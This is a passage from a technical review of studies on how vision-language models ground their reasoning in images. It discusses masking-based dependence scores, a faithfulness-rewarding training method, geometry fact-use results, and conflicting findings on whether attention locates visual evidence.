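Here p_t is the set of next-token probabilities with the original image, and p̃_t is the set with the masked one. Suppose the original image gives "55" a probability of 0.9 and everything else a combined 0.1, and masking changes these to 0.3 and 0.7. Then D_t is 0.79. For a word like "therefore", the probabilities might hardly change, and D_t would be close to 0.

This directly tests dependence on the image, but like ContextCite, it can miss dependence that passes through the model's own earlier text. Once the model has written "55°", later steps that copy the number would have a low D_t.

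The researchers used the measure in training by rewarding correct answers in which attention to the image was more than twice as high from the words that depended on it as from the other words. On a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score across seven benchmarks from 49.2 to 51.3.

They also had another AI model check 788 responses to geometry problems for two things, whether the response stated the relevant facts from the diagram and whether it then used them correctly:

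| Model | Relevant facts stated | Stated facts used correctly | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-SR1-7B | 74.6% | 49.4% | 41.8% |
| Vision-R1-7B | 70.2% | 54.3% | 41.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.2% | 63.3% | 26.5% |
| The same model after Faithful-MR1 training | 61.3% | 66.7% | 45.1% |

Vision-SR1-7B stated the most facts but failed to use about half of them correctly, so using evidence is a separate problem from finding it. The paper also claims that accuracy depends more on using facts than on perceiving them. The table gives only mixed support for that claim, because the untrained Qwen model used the facts well but had by far the fewest right answers.

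### Where the findings conflict

Liu and colleagues compared patches within an image, while Mann and colleagues compared right answers with wrong ones, so both can be right. If a model always gave evidence patches five times as much attention as other patches, whether or not it answered correctly, its attention would locate the evidence perfectly (an AUROC of 1) but predict correctness no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5). Entropy and the number of bright areas don't depend on location, so a tight cluster of attention on the wrong object counts as well focused.

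Measures that do include location may be more informative about correctness. *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) measured the share of attention between image patches that involved regions relevant to the question. This share averaged 13.1% for 100 right answers and 4.2% for 100 wrong ones. The result fits with Liu and colleagues' results, since evidence patches can get more attention than other patches in both groups and still get less when the answer is wrong than when it is right. But the measure requires someone to mark the relevant regions first, which a person relying on a model's answer usually can't do.

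Two studies disagree on how well attention locates evidence. *AnswerMap* asked models to point to an object and checked whether attention was high at that point. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the AUROC was 0.38 even in the best layer, which is worse than chance. Liu and colleagues found 0.89 for the best layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their removal of isolated bright patches can't explain the difference, because they scored the layers before that step. The two teams used different models and tasks, and printed text may be easier to locate with attention than a described object.
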